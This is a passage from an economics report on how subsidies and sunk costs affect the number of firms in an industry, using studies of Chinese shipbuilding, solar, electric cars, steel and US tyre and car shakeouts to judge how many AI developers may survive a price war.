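A subsidy on each unit of output also adds firms. In Polo's version of the model, where n is the number of firms, n + 1 is proportional to the gap between the unit cost of production and the highest price any buyer would pay. Suppose the highest price is 100 and the unit cost is 50. A subsidy of 10 per unit widens the gap from 50 to 60. This raises n + 1 by a fifth, so a market with five firms can then support six.

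Even without a subsidy, this kind of market attracts too many firms. In the example, the best number is two, not five, when the benefit to buyers is weighed against the fixed costs. Mankiw and Whinston, in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, explain that a new firm takes some of its sales from existing ones. The new firm gains from those sales, but the industry has only paid another fixed cost to make the same goods. Polo notes that the result can reverse when products differ and buyers value variety. AI models differ, so it is less clear that the AI market has too many developers.

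### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all firms as identical, so it cannot predict which six will leave. It assumes fairly gentle competition, in which the price stays above unit cost however many firms there are. In a severe price war between identical products, two firms are enough to push the price down to unit cost, and neither recovers its fixed cost. Tougher price competition therefore means fewer survivors. The formula also holds the fixed cost, F, constant, but the fixed cost of a frontier AI model has grown along with the market.

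Its most important omission is time. The six extra firms leave only if F is a cost they have to keep paying. If F is a one-off setup cost, all eleven firms have already paid it when the subsidy ends. Each still earns S/144 by staying, so none has a reason to close. Withdrawing a subsidy therefore closes existing factories if it covered annual costs, but only stops new ones if it covered construction. Much of an AI developer's fixed cost recurs, because a model falls behind within months and the developer has to train another.

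### Why are firms slow to leave?

A firm should close when it would get more by closing than by continuing. Many firms would get very little by closing. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a steel plant, which its owner cannot sell or use for anything else. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and would fetch 20 as scrap. An investor builds it only if its future earnings are worth at least 100, but an owner keeps it running as long as they are worth more than 20. When future earnings are worth between 20 and 100, no firm enters or leaves.

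This gap can keep the number of firms too high for a long time. *Very Simple Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics* (Abbring, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) estimated a model of entry and exit for local cinema markets in the United States. After a permanent change in demand, a market's initial number of cinemas still affected how many operated there 10 to 15 years later. Without sunk costs, the number of cinemas in the model adjusted almost instantly.

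Sunk costs probably deter exit less in AI. A developer's most expensive assets are its chips, which other developers are eager to rent, as SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Alphabet show. Spending on training is sunk, but the resulting model loses value quickly whether or not the developer stays.

A firm may also stay because it expects a rival to give up first. Economists call this a war of attrition. Suppose two firms each lose $1 billion a year while both remain, and the survivor will gain a position worth $5 billion. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 20 percent chance of quitting in that year. If both firms follow the same strategy, each quits at a rate of 20 percent a year, and the contest lasts two and a half years on average. A subsidy that halves the losses also halves the rate of quitting, so the average contest lasts five years. A bigger prize also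 prolongs the contest. AI developers can therefore sustain very heavy losses as long as their investors expect an even larger reward.

Takahashi (2015), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, measured this kind of waiting among American cinemas in the 1950s, when demand was falling. Competition delayed closures by an average of 2.7 years beyond the timing that would have maximised the industry's profits. An earlier version (Takahashi 2011) showed that loss-making cinemas stayed open if they expected to outlast their competitors.

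Firms also have less reason to leave an industry if they expect to be rescued. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) calls a firm's budget constraint soft when another institution, typically the state, will pay for spending beyond the firm's earnings. The more likely the firm thinks a rescue is, the softer the constraint, so an expected rescue can keep a firm going before the government has paid anything. Kornai also argues that such firms respond less to prices. A price war may therefore fail to drive them out.

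Governments find it hard to rule out rescues in advance. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares this problem with other cases in which someone cannot credibly commit to a future action. For example, a project may have used up 100 million yuan and need another 30 million to produce something worth 40 million. Nobody would have approved it at a total of 130 million, but once the first 100 million is gone, spending the other 30 million makes sense. A firm that foresees this has little reason to control its spending.

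Officials' concern for their careers makes the problem worse. According to *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, bureaucrats who supervise a failing state-owned firm prefer to keep it running and gamble on a recovery, because privatising it would mean admitting they had failed.

In China, local governments often protect firms that the central government would like to see merge or close. *Beyond overcapacity*, a report by the German think tank MERICS, describes local authorities giving construction contracts to local steelmakers and barring steel from neighbouring provinces. It also finds that consolidation among carmakers slowed once the survivors had become important to their regions. Some weak AI developers may get similar protection from their provinces, but a local government would lose far fewer jobs if an AI developer closed than if a steelworks or car plant did.

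### How much did China subsidise its shipyards?

At the turn of the century, China built less than a tenth of the world's ships. The central government made shipbuilding a strategic industry in its five-year plan for 2006 to 2010, and twelve provinces gave it a similar status. New shipyards got cheap coastal land and quicker licences, which Barwick and colleagues class as entry subsidies. Investment subsidies included low-interest long-term loans and tax breaks on new equipment. Production subsidies included cheap steel, export credits and loans to ship buyers.

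Few records show how much all this cost, partly because trade agreements prohibit many such subsidies. Barwick and colleagues therefore inferred the amounts from the yards' behavior. They combined quarterly data on orders and deliveries at shipyards worldwide, from 1998 to early 2014, with Chinese government data on each yard's assets and ownership. Their sample contains 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards.

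Their model is a more realistic version of the entry game. Every quarter, each yard chooses how many ships to build, given what its rivals are building. It then learns how much it would get by closing and selling up, and closes if that is more than the value of continuing. Yards that stay decide how much to invest, which lowers their future costs. Potential new yards compare the cost of entering with the profit they expect over their lifetime. Unlike the firms in the simple formula, the yards differ in size, location, age and efficiency.

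Barwick and colleagues infer subsidies from unexplained drops in shipyards' costs. If yards build more ships than the market price and their earlier costs would justify, their costs must have fallen. After accounting for any drop due to cheaper steel or larger yards, they attribute the rest to government support. They estimate that production subsidies were worth 14 to 18 percent of the average ship price from 2006 to 2008, and less after that. Investment subsidies covered 27 percent of the basic cost of new investment in those years and 46 percent from 2009. Entry subsidies covered 51 to 64 percent of entry costs, depending on the province.

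The subsidies from 2006 to 2013 totaled 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), almost half of the industry's revenue over that period. Entry subsidies made up 431 billion of this, production subsidies 156 billion and investment subsidies 37 billion.

The figure for entry subsidies is the largest and probably the least reliable. Researchers can estimate production costs from each order a yard takes, but they have to infer the cost of entering from how many yards entered. If investors in 2007 were too optimistic about the shipping boom, the estimated subsidy could partly reflect their optimism. Some of the support, such as quicker licensing, also cost the government little or nothing. Barwick and colleagues consider the total plausible, because the subsidies brought in about 80 additional yards worth a few billion yuan each. They have a better check on production subsidies, where using Japanese and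 South Korean yards as a comparison group gave similar results.

### What happened to the number of yards?

Barwick and colleagues then simulated the industry without the subsidies:

| 2006 to 2013 | With subsidies | Without subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese yards that entered | 143 | 64 |
| Chinese yards that left | 38 | 43 |
| Net increase | 105 | 21 |
| Investment by Chinese yards | 80 billion yuan | 33 billion yuan |

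The subsidies raised entry by about 120 percent and investment by about 140 percent. They left China with 84 more yards, 79 from extra entry and five from fewer closures. The effect on closures is surprisingly small, given the reasons to expect support to slow exit. One explanation is that only about 1 percent of yards closed in a given quarter, or roughly 4 percent a year, so there were few closures for the subsidies to prevent. The extra entrants also added to the number of weak yards that could close. The model predicts too few exits after 2006, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the figure of five.

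Chinese shipbuilding became much less concentrated between 2004 and 2013. Its HHI fell from 1,200 to less than 500, so the effective number of firms rose from about eight to more than twenty. Some of this would have happened without subsidies, since 64 yards would have entered anyway.

Ship prices collapsed after the financial crisis of 2008, and many of the new yards soon had little work. Yards without orders stayed open in the hope of another boom, even though an idle yard cost about 15 million yuan a quarter. Without the subsidies, output relative to capital would have been 19 percent higher from 2009 to 2013.

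The subsidies raised China's share of the world shipbuilding market by more than 40 percent, and 70 percent of the extra output replaced ships that Japan and South Korea would have built. But over the long run, each yuan of subsidy added only 0.18 yuan to the profits of Chinese yards.

Foreign shipyards lost 144 billion yuan in profit, but few closed, and those that did had accounted for only 1.6 percent of world production. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024) report in a companion article, *Industrial Policy*, that no substantial foreign exit had occurred by 2023. Cheap Chinese models could similarly cost American AI developers a great deal of money without driving any of them out of the market.

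### Which subsidies add the most firms?

Barwick and colleagues also simulated each type of subsidy by itself, following the effects to 2050:

| Subsidy | Extra profit per yuan of subsidy | Extra revenue per yuan of subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Entry only | 0.32 yuan | 0.66 yuan |
| Production only | 0.50 yuan | 1.53 yuan |
| Investment only | 0.74 yuan | 1.53 yuan |
| All three together | 0.18 yuan | 0.72 yuan |

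Entry subsidies did the worst because they mostly attracted small, high-cost yards that would not otherwise have found it profitable to enter. Only 49 percent of the entry money went to yards more efficient than the median, about what random allocation would achieve. The more efficient half received 82 percent of production subsidies and 68 percent of investment subsidies, because efficient yards built and invested more and so collected more. These subsidies also helped yards grow, and larger yards had lower costs. New yards were idle more often than those that existed before 2005, and less likely to invest.

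Combining the three subsidies did worse than any one of them alone. Entry subsidies brought in weak shipyards, and the other two then gave those yards enough income to survive. A government that pays firms both to enter and to keep operating should therefore expect more firms than either policy would produce alone.

Production and investment subsidies can still fragment an industry if every firm qualifies for them. In shipbuilding, they kept some unprofitable yards open. But for the same money, a subsidy that grows with output tends to leave fewer and larger firms than one that pays for setting up a new firm.

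### The entry halt and the White List

In 2009, the Chinese government stopped accepting applications for new shipyards. It still let investors finish projects it had already approved, and let firms already registered to repair ships start building them. Entry fell from more than 30 yards a year during the boom to 15 in 2009, and to almost none within a couple of years. The government also raised investment subsidies for existing yards, which helped them keep investing while ship prices were low.

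In 2013 the government set standards for shipbuilders, and in 2014 it published a "White List" of 60 firms that met them and would get priority for subsidies and bank loans. Firms outside the list often could not borrow on favourable terms. The government could therefore use the list to reduce the number of yards without ordering any to close.

To test the government's choices, Barwick and colleagues ranked yards by expected profit and compared the top 56 with the 56 yards on the official list that they could match to their data. Only 31 yards, just over half, were on both lists. State-owned yards made up 65 percent of the official list but 55 percent of the list based on profit, so the official list favoured state ownership over efficiency. Supporting only the top 56 yards by expected profit would have produced extra profit equal to 71 percent of the money spent, compared with 37 percent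 for supporting all yards after 2013.

The number of active yards peaked in 2009 and had fallen by almost 50 percent by 2020, an average decline of about 6 percent a year. The fall in orders, the halt to entry and the loss of cheap credit all contributed, but the simulations do not separate their effects on closures. The apparent effect of subsidies also depends on when the yards are counted. Subsidies would have seemed to create a crowded industry in 2009, but by 2020 that industry was well into a shakeout.

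The effect of a subsidy also depends on when the government pays it. The government paid out about 90 percent of the shipbuilding money between 2006 and 2008, when high prices were already attracting new yards. In a simulation with only production and investment subsidies, the money returned 38 percent when spent during the boom and 70 percent when the same amount was spent during the slump. Fewer weak yards were operating in the slump, so less of the money went to them. Announcing an end date also helped, because investors are less willing to build a yard that depends on a subsidy they know will stop. The best duration was three to five years.

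Shipbuilding is an imperfect guide to AI. It uses mature technology, and Barwick and colleagues found no evidence that shipyards' costs fell as they gained experience. It also had hundreds of producers worldwide, so one more yard made little difference to the others. The differences between types of subsidy should apply to AI better than the numerical estimates do. Most of the known state money in AI has gone into DeepSeek, which was already an established developer, so this funding resembles an investment subsidy far more than an entry subsidy. Provincial support for local start-ups is closer to the entry subsidies that led to many new shipyards along China's coast. Over the next few years, the money that has already reached DeepSeek is more likely to delay an exit than to add another developer.

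## How many firms survived past price wars?

After the number of firms in an industry peaks, a price war typically reduces it by 4 to 11 percent a year. After ten years, two thirds of the firms remain at the low rate and fewer than a third at the high rate. The rates look similar with and without large subsidies, although there are few subsidised cases and their counts are rough. Most of the firms that exited were small, but some of the largest producers of solar panels, display panels and memory chips exited too.

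### How fast did the number of firms fall?

The net annual decline is the constant yearly rate that would take an industry from its peak number of firms to a later number:

net annual decline = 1 − (later number / peak number)^(1/years)

The United States had 278 tyre makers in 1922 and 122 in 1929, a compound decline of 11.1 percent a year. Buenstorf and Klepper's *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* puts the average exit rate much higher, at 19.7 percent a year from 1922 to 1930. The number of firms fell more slowly because new ones replaced some of those that left, with 24 entering in 1923 and 17 in each of the next two years.

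The estimated annual rate of decline depends heavily on the end year. The number of tyre makers fell by 6.0 percent a year over the 28 years to 1950, when 49 remained. Extending the period to about 1980, when 43 remained, lowers the rate to 3.2 percent. The tyre shakeout was fastest at the start, so a long-run average would understate the losses in the first few years.

| Case | Number of firms | Years | Net annual decline | Leaders' share | What the state did |
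|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese solar, 2011–13 | hundreds closed, total unknown | 2 | unknown | unknown | revived demand with installation targets |
| Chinese solar, since 2023 | more than 40 left, total unknown | about 3 | unknown | five or six firms: over 80% of polysilicon capacity | local incentives, then cost and energy rules |
| Chinese electric cars, registered makers, 2019–23 | about 500 to about 100 | 4 | 33% | BYD: about a third | purchase subsidies, local investment and rescues |
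| Chinese electric cars, brands on sale, 2024–25 | 137 to 129 | 1 | 6% | BYD: about a third | as above |
| Chinese steel, 2015–22 | no consistent count | 7 | unknown | ten firms: about 34%, rising to 43% | ordered closures and arranged mergers |
| LCD television panels, worldwide, 2018–25 | about 10 to 7 | 7 | 5% | three Chinese firms: about two thirds | Chinese local governments financed plants |
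| DRAM memory chips, worldwide, 1995–2013 | about 20 to about 6 | 18 | 6 to 7% | three firms: over 90% | several governments supported their own producers |
| US cars, about 1909–41 | 272 to 9 | 32 | 10% | three firms: over 80% in 1930 | no comparable subsidy |
| US tyres, 1922–50 | 278 to 49 | 28 | 6% | four firms: 79% in 1931 | no comparable subsidy |
| US televisions, about 1950–89 | 105 to 21 | about 40 | 4% | unknown | no comparable subsidy |
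| Lasers, ten years to about 2009 | halved | 10 | 7% | unknown | no comparable subsidy |

The American counts of car, tyre and television makers are the most reliable, because researchers tried to identify every producer. Their dates are less certain. Klepper's *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries* charts the numbers of car and television makers without labelling the exact years. If the figure of nine carmakers belongs to the late 1960s instead of 1941, the rate of decline drops from 10 percent a year to 6 percent. The counts for display panels and memory chips are rough tallies of the main producers.

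Chinese shipbuilding, where the number of active yards fell by about 6 percent a year after 2009, is near the middle of the range.

### Chinese solar: two price wars

Chinese solar manufacturers expanded quickly in 2009 and 2010, mostly on borrowed money, and exported 90 percent of their output. European governments then cut their support for solar power during the euro crisis, and the United States imposed duties on Chinese panels. Hundreds of Chinese firms stopped operating, according to *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Even Suntech, recently the world's largest panel maker, collapsed in 2013, as did its rival LDK. The Chinese government ended the crisis by setting high targets for solar installation at home and agreeing on minimum export prices with the European Union. The surviving firms emerged larger and more competitive.

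The second price war began in 2023. After China announced its climate targets in 2020, local governments competed for solar factories by offering land, tax breaks and finance. The offers attracted firms with no background in the industry, including a toy maker and a clothing manufacturer. By 2024 the world's factories could produce more than twice as many panels as customers installed.

Panel prices halved in 2023 and fell another 25 percent in 2024, to about 38 percent of their starting level. The price of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, fell much further. PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon producers to shut down one-third of production capacity, reports say* gives prices of 235 yuan per kilogram in February 2023 and 32 yuan in May 2024, a fall of 86 percent in 15 months.

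CSIS counts more than 40 smaller firms that went bankrupt, sold themselves or left the industry. It does not give the total number of firms, so readers cannot calculate an exit rate. The count also combines closures with acquisitions, even though a bankrupt firm's factory may shut while a buyer usually wants to keep an acquired factory running.

The OECD found that solar was the most heavily subsidised of 15 industries it tracked from 2005 to 2024. Subsidies averaged almost 3.2 percent of solar firms' revenue, compared with 0.9 percent across all 15. The solar figure is not comparable with the estimate for Chinese shipyards, where subsidies came to almost half of revenue. The shipbuilding estimate includes the value of help with setting up new yards, while the OECD's database covers large manufacturers and probably misses much of what local governments gave to small newcomers.

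The OECD concludes that subsidies helped Chinese producers withstand low prices while many foreign producers left the market. The market share of producers based in OECD countries fell from 80 percent in 2005 to less than 10 percent in 2023. In 2024, tax concessions and cheap loans to Chinese producers fell, but government grants stayed close to their previous level. Overall, subsidies fell much less than the firms' financial results did.

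China's leading solar companies have lost a lot of money without closing. Listed companies' combined losses for 2025 probably exceeded 50 billion yuan ($7.3 billion), according to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026). 北京商报's *光伏三季报扫描* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading companies made a loss in the first nine months of 2026. The exception was Sungrow, which specialises in inverters, the devices that convert a panel's output for the grid.

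Yet eight of the ten took in more cash from their operations than they paid out. A company's reported losses include the falling value of factories it has already paid for, so it can report a loss and still have enough cash to continue. Owners gain nothing by closing these factories, even though nobody would build them today.

### The attempt to buy out polysilicon makers

Polysilicon should be the easiest part of the solar industry to consolidate. Liu Hanyuan, the chairman of Tongwei, the largest producer, told 第一财经 in November 2026 that fewer than 20 firms in the world make it and that the largest five or six have more than 80 percent of capacity.

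In mid-2025 the leading producers planned to raise about 50 billion yuan to buy roughly a third of China's capacity and shut it down. They set up a company to do this in December, but with only 3 billion yuan in capital. Without borrowing, the company could have bought about 2 percent of the country's capacity at the planned price.

The antitrust regulator stopped the plan on January 6, 2026. It told the producers that they had been coordinating output and raising prices since July 2025, and it banned agreements on production, capacity, prices or the division of profits, according to pv magazine. Polysilicon futures fell 9 percent on January 8 and another 8 percent the next day.

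Cooperation then broke down. When a reporter for 期货日报, a Chinese futures newspaper, visited producers in Xinjiang in June, those with the lowest costs were running at or above full capacity to win market share, while weaker ones were cutting back. A year earlier, many had reduced output together. The price had risen from about 30,000 yuan a tonne to more than 60,000 while they cooperated, and had since fallen to about 40,000.

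In the summer the government tried rules on cost instead. On July 27 the industry association published a standard method for calculating costs, developed under the guidance of the regulator that had stopped the buyout. Ten days later, eight producers with more than 90 percent of effective capacity promised not to sell below full cost, as pv magazine's *Chinese polysilicon majors pledge to end loss-making sales* (2026) reports. A mandatory limit on energy use will take effect on January 1, 2027, and could force inefficient plants to upgrade or close. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) describes faster consolidation as one aim of the new standards.

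The promise did not settle the matter, and the eight producers met again on October 11 to discuss below-cost sales and output cuts, according to *Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply* (2026). Output fell 19.5 percent in November, to 88,100 tonnes, as 第一财经's *硅业分会：预计12月国内多晶硅产量将减至8.5万吨左右，环比降幅约3.5%* (2026) reports. At that rate, the industry would use only a third of the roughly 3.2 million tonnes of annual capacity it had in January. Liu said in November that the efforts against involution had achieved little.

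As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the buyout had resumed, but ordinary acquisitions had continued. *中國太陽能整併加速，TCL 中環收購一道新能源* (TechNews, 2026) reports that the wafer maker TCL Zhonghuan completed its purchase of the panel maker DAS Solar in July. *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) reports that Tongwei has antitrust clearance to buy Qinghai Lihao, one of the eight producers that signed the August promise. In late November, 第一财经 noted that larger firms were absorbing some small and medium-sized ones, but that no merger big enough to change the balance of supply and demand was in sight.

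Falling demand has made the solar price war worse. China connected 110 gigawatts of new solar power to the grid in the first nine months of 2026, less than half as much as in the same period of 2025. AI developers have cut prices while demand for their models was growing, so they are under less pressure to leave the market than solar firms.

### Cars, steel, display panels and memory chips

**Electric cars.** China's national government subsidized purchases from 2010 to 2022, and cities and provinces invested in local carmakers. Bloomberg reported about 500 registered makers in 2019 and about 100 in 2023. This implies a decline of 33 percent a year, by far the fastest in the table, but many of the 500 had never sold cars in significant numbers. An equivalent count of AI developers would include every start-up that had announced plans to train a large model.

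Tesla's price cuts in late 2022 and early 2023 set off a price war in China that was still going on in 2025, when officials summoned carmakers and told them to stop. WM Motor went bankrupt in 2023. The maker of the luxury brand HiPhi halted production in 2024, and Jiyue, a venture of Baidu and Geely, collapsed at the end of that year. Neta's parent entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2025. BYD and Geely grew. Nio had survived a cash crisis in 2020 because investors led by the city of Hefei put in 7 billion yuan.

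Forecasters expected far more exits than this. The consultancy AlixPartners predicted in 2024 that only 19 of 137 electric-car brands in China would be profitable by 2030. A year later it counted 129 brands and expected 15 to be financially viable by 2030. The number of brands had fallen by 6 percent in that year, and it would have to fall by about 35 percent every year for only 15 to be left by 2030.

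The prediction could still come true, because a brand can stay on sale for years without being viable. AlixPartners expected local governments to keep some unprofitable brands going to protect jobs. But anyone who read "15 viable brands" as "15 surviving brands" would have expected the number of brands to fall about six times as fast as it did in the first year. Forecasts about AI developers are also ambiguous between viability and survival.

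**Steel.** Local governments supported steelmakers for their jobs and tax revenue, and a construction boom after 2008 encouraged them to expand. When demand weakened in 2014 and 2015, prices fell below many mills' costs. The central government then ordered capacity cuts of 100 to 150 million tonnes over five years and created a 100 billion yuan fund to help laid-off steelworkers and coal miners. Officials reported reaching the upper target in three years. They also closed illegal furnaces with about 140 million tonnes of capacity.

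Prices recovered, and the state merged several of its largest steelmakers, but the ten largest firms' share of output rose only from about 34 percent in 2015 to 43 percent in 2022. Total output grew over the same period. The steel campaign shows that a government can end a price war by closing capacity and still leave the industry fragmented.

In pv magazine's *Why China is struggling to consolidate its PV industry* (2026), the interviewer contrasted the government's success in coal and steel with its difficulties in solar. One likely reason for the difference is that the state owns many of the largest steelmakers and could order them to merge, while most solar manufacturers are private.

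**Display panels.** Chinese cities paid much of the cost of new LCD factories for companies such as BOE to build local electronics industries. The new plants lowered prices across the industry, and several foreign producers withdrew. Samsung stopped making LCD panels in 2022, Sharp closed its large Japanese plant for television panels in 2024, and LG sold its last big LCD television plant, in Guangzhou, to China's TCL in 2025. BOE also took over the main plants of CEC Panda, a struggling Chinese competitor.

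The price war eased once three Chinese companies had most of the market and began to limit production when demand was weak. The number of producers fell by only about 5 percent a year, but those that left included Samsung and LG, which had once led the industry. Samsung and LG also had a better alternative, since both make more advanced OLED screens. A rich AI developer could similarly give up training frontier models while keeping its cloud or advertising business.

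About 20 companies made DRAM chips, the main working memory of computers, in the mid-1990s. Governments in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had encouraged the industry, and each new factory had to run near full capacity to pay for itself. When demand fell, producers kept their factories running and prices collapsed. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009, and Japan's Elpida in 2012.

Public money did not always save firms. South Korean creditor banks, several of them state-owned, rescued Hynix in the early 2000s, which is now one of the three leaders. Japan's state development bank put 30 billion yen into Elpida in 2009, but Elpida went bankrupt less than three years later and the American company Micron bought it. Samsung, Hynix and Micron then controlled more than 90 percent of the market. A few small producers, such as Taiwan's Nanya, also survived. If only the three leaders count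 as survivors, the number of firms declined by about 10 percent a year since 1995 instead of 6 or 7.

China has since financed a new DRAM maker, CXMT. The number of firms can therefore rise again after a shakeout if a government is willing to pay for a new one.

### Price wars without large subsidies

American makers of cars, tyres and televisions went through shakeouts as severe as any in the subsidised industries, even though their markets were mostly growing. Tyre production rose strongly until 1929, but more than half of the producers disappeared in the seven years before then.

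Falling demand therefore cannot explain the start of the tyre shakeout. The shakeout followed a rush of new firms. Between 1917 and 1922, 249 firms entered, and more than 56 percent of them lasted less than five years. They survived an average of seven years, compared with 13 for earlier entrants.

Early entrants were also far more likely to become leaders. Of the 105 firms that started making tyres between 1901 and 1911, Klepper classes 11 as eventual leaders, or about 10 percent. Of the 406 that entered from 1912 to 1925, five became leaders, or about 1 percent. The pattern was similar in televisions, where seven of the 72 firms that entered from 1946 to 1948 became leaders, compared with one of the 84 that entered later.

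Many early leaders already had experience in a related business. Radio manufacturers became the leading makers of televisions, and the larger and more experienced ones lasted longest. This favours companies such as Google, which had done AI research for years before it sold a chatbot. But in semiconductors, early leaders such as General Electric and RCA lost their places to newer firms despite their experience. Klepper found that spinoffs (firms founded by former employees of existing ones) did especially well in semiconductors and cars. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, fits this pattern.

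### Why do shakeouts happen?

Economists disagree about why so many firms leave a growing industry. Klepper's explanation is that research is worth more to a large firm than to a small one. In his model, a firm's profit in one period is:

profit = (price − unit cost + savings from research) × output − cost of research − cost of expanding

Research that lowers production costs saves money on every unit a firm sells, but the research costs the same whatever the firm's output. Suppose a $10 million project lowers the cost of a tyre by $1. A firm that sells 50 million tyres would gain $40 million, while one that sells 5 million would lose $5 million. The large firm therefore does the research, earns more and grows further. Its expansion pushes the price down until new firms stop entering and the smallest and least capable existing ones leave.

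Jovanovic and MacDonald instead attribute shakeouts to a major invention that raises the most efficient size of a firm. Many firms enter to try to exploit it. Those that succeed expand, which lowers the price and forces the others out. For tyres, the proposed invention was the Banbury mixer, a machine patented in 1916 that blended rubber with chemicals.

Utterback and Suárez emphasise the arrival of a dominant design. Until it is clear which version of a product customers prefer, new firms can enter with their own ideas. Once one design becomes standard, firms compete to make it cheaply, and those that are poor at production drop out. In tyres, the obvious candidate for the dominant design is the balloon tyre of 1923.

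A fourth explanation, from Horvath, Schivardi and Woywode, does not depend on technology. Good results at existing firms attract many entrants at once. These entrants do not know how capable they are until they try, and many fail a few years later.

Buenstorf and Klepper tested these explanations with about 12,600 American tyre patents and a 1920 trade directory. They focused on the cord tyre, a more durable design that grew from 10 percent of sales in 1917 to nearly all of them by 1925. Of the 162 producers in the directory, 122 made cord tyres, and after 1920 their annual exit rate was 52 percent lower than the other producers'. Large firms were the least likely to leave among the cord producers, but size made little difference among the rest.

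The results fit Klepper's theory best. The five largest producers had about 66 percent of the market in the 1920s but 81 percent of tyre makers' patents. The Banbury mixer gave no producer much of an advantage, because its inventor's employer sold it to everyone and helped customers install it. Few tyre makers patented anything related to it. The results also count against the fourth explanation, since a firm's technology affected its survival even after Buenstorf and Klepper allowed for the firm's age.

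This evidence comes from one industry, and one of the researchers had proposed the theory they were testing. Well-run firms may also have adopted the cord tyre sooner and been more likely to survive for reasons unrelated to it.

The theories differ on what would cause a shakeout in AI. If Klepper is right, it would come gradually, as developers with more customers spread the cost of research over more sales. If Jovanovic and MacDonald are right, a single advance that only a few developers can exploit could cause it suddenly. Under the dominant-design theory, it would start when models become hard to tell apart.

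### Do faster price declines bring earlier shakeouts?

Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, found that shakeouts tend to begin sooner in industries where prices fall faster. They had complete figures for eight products:

| Product | Average annual price decline before the shakeout | Age of the industry when the shakeout began |
|---|---|---|
| Phonograph records | 3% | 36 years |
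| Zippers | 4% | 63 years |
| Electric shavers | 5% | 8 years |
| Televisions | 5% | 33 years |
| Styrene | 6% | 31 years |
| DDT | 20% | 12 years |
| Fluorescent lamps | 21% | 2 years |
| Penicillin | 57% | 7 years |

Their explanation is that a firm often leaves when its equipment needs replacing. Until then, it may as well keep using the machines it has already paid for. Many firms buy their first equipment when the industry is new, so many of them have to decide at about the same time whether to replace it or leave. Faster technical progress brings that decision forward by making equipment obsolete sooner.

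In the model, the equipment's lifetime T depends on the interest rate r, the yearly cost c of maintaining a machine that costs 1 to buy, and the rate of technical progress g, which equals the rate at which the price falls:

((r + c)/c) × (r + g) = g × e^(−rT) + r × e^(gT)

Jovanovic and Tse set r at 7 percent and c at 3.9 percent, the value that best fitted the eight products. The resulting curve has an R-squared of 0.53, so it accounts for about half of the variation in when shakeouts began. Its errors are large: prices of electric shavers and televisions fell at the same rate, but the shaver shakeout came 25 years earlier. Part of that gap may arise because televisions are dated from 1929, when hardly anyone could buy one.

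Airlines provide some direct evidence that old equipment is linked to exit. From 1960 to 2003, the aircraft of American airlines that left the industry averaged 17 years old, compared with 10.4 years for those that survived. Old aircraft may not have caused the exits, since they could also be a symptom of an airline that was already short of money.

AI prices are falling at rates outside the range of these data. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold. Even a ninefold fall is a decline of 89 percent, and only one of the eight products, penicillin, had a decline above 21 percent. The fast end of the curve is therefore based almost entirely on penicillin.

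Extending the curve to AI gives an implausible result. If prices fall ninefold a year, the continuous rate g is 2.2, and the equation gives a shakeout after about two years. If they fall 50-fold, it gives a little over one year. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, so the shakeout should have started by 2022, but xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all began in 2023.

The model also assumes that the product stays the same while it gets cheaper. But AI customers keep moving to better models, and the average launch price of Chinese models rose in 2026 while the price of older capabilities kept falling. AI is far beyond penicillin on the curve if the equation uses the price of older capabilities, but it doesn't fit the curve if the equation uses launch prices.

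The idea about replacement may be more useful than the curve. A frontier AI developer has to decide every year or so whether to pay for another generation of chips and another large training run. Developers are more likely to give up at these points than partway through the life of equipment they already own.

### Are famous shakeouts typical?

Economists have studied cars and tyres closely partly because their shakeouts were severe. Klepper describes cars, tyres, penicillin and televisions as four extreme cases. A base rate taken only from them would overstate how many firms usually leave.

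Shakeouts seem to be common. Jovanovic and Tse list 28 products for which an earlier study by Gort and Klepper recorded whether a shakeout had started by 1973. It had for 26 of them, all except ballpoint pens and microfilm readers. Four of the 26 shakeouts began in 1973 itself, so some of those four may have been brief dips. The list shows only whether the number of firms fell, so it supports a high probability of some decline in a maturing industry, but not of a decline as large as the car industry's.

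The number of American laser producers rose for about 35 years, then halved in the next ten. Different users needed different kinds of laser, so a firm could do well in one part of the market without competing in the others. The shakeout came after a new type of laser began to compete in many of those parts at once. AI developers sell general-purpose models that compete for many of the same tasks, so they are more like tyre makers than early laser makers. If customers came to prefer separate models for fields such as medicine or engineering, more developers could survive.

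Another bias comes from measuring each industry from its peak. The number of firms cannot rise above its peak, so every case in the table has to show a decline. In 1917, when there were 157 tyre makers, an observer who applied a typical rate of decline would have expected about 115 five years later, but there were 278. The rates in the table apply to AI only if the number of developers has peaked, and nobody can be sure that it has.

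Most of the firms in these counts were also very small. The number of tyre makers fell by 229, or more than 80 percent, between 1922 and 1950, but the four that led the industry in 1922 were still its main producers for decades afterwards. The choice available to most customers therefore shrank much less than the number of firms. In display panels, the departure of Samsung and LG changed the industry more, although the number of firms fell by only three.

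For the strict count of three AI developers, the relevant cases are leading firms that failed, such as Suntech in solar panels and Elpida in memory chips. There are too few of these cases to give a reliable failure rate.

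## How many developers can the cost of frontier models support?

A growing market normally supports more firms, but it may not if the firms compete by spending ever more on quality, as frontier AI developers do. High costs limit the number of leaders quite tightly but have much less effect on the number of developers a few months behind, because training runs have cost less than forecasters expected and followers can copy much of what the leaders discover.

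### Why a bigger market may not hold more firms

The free-entry formula used earlier for subsidised industries takes the fixed cost as given. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton lets firms choose that cost. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. Sutton calls it endogenous when the firm decides how much to spend, for example on research that makes customers willing to pay more.

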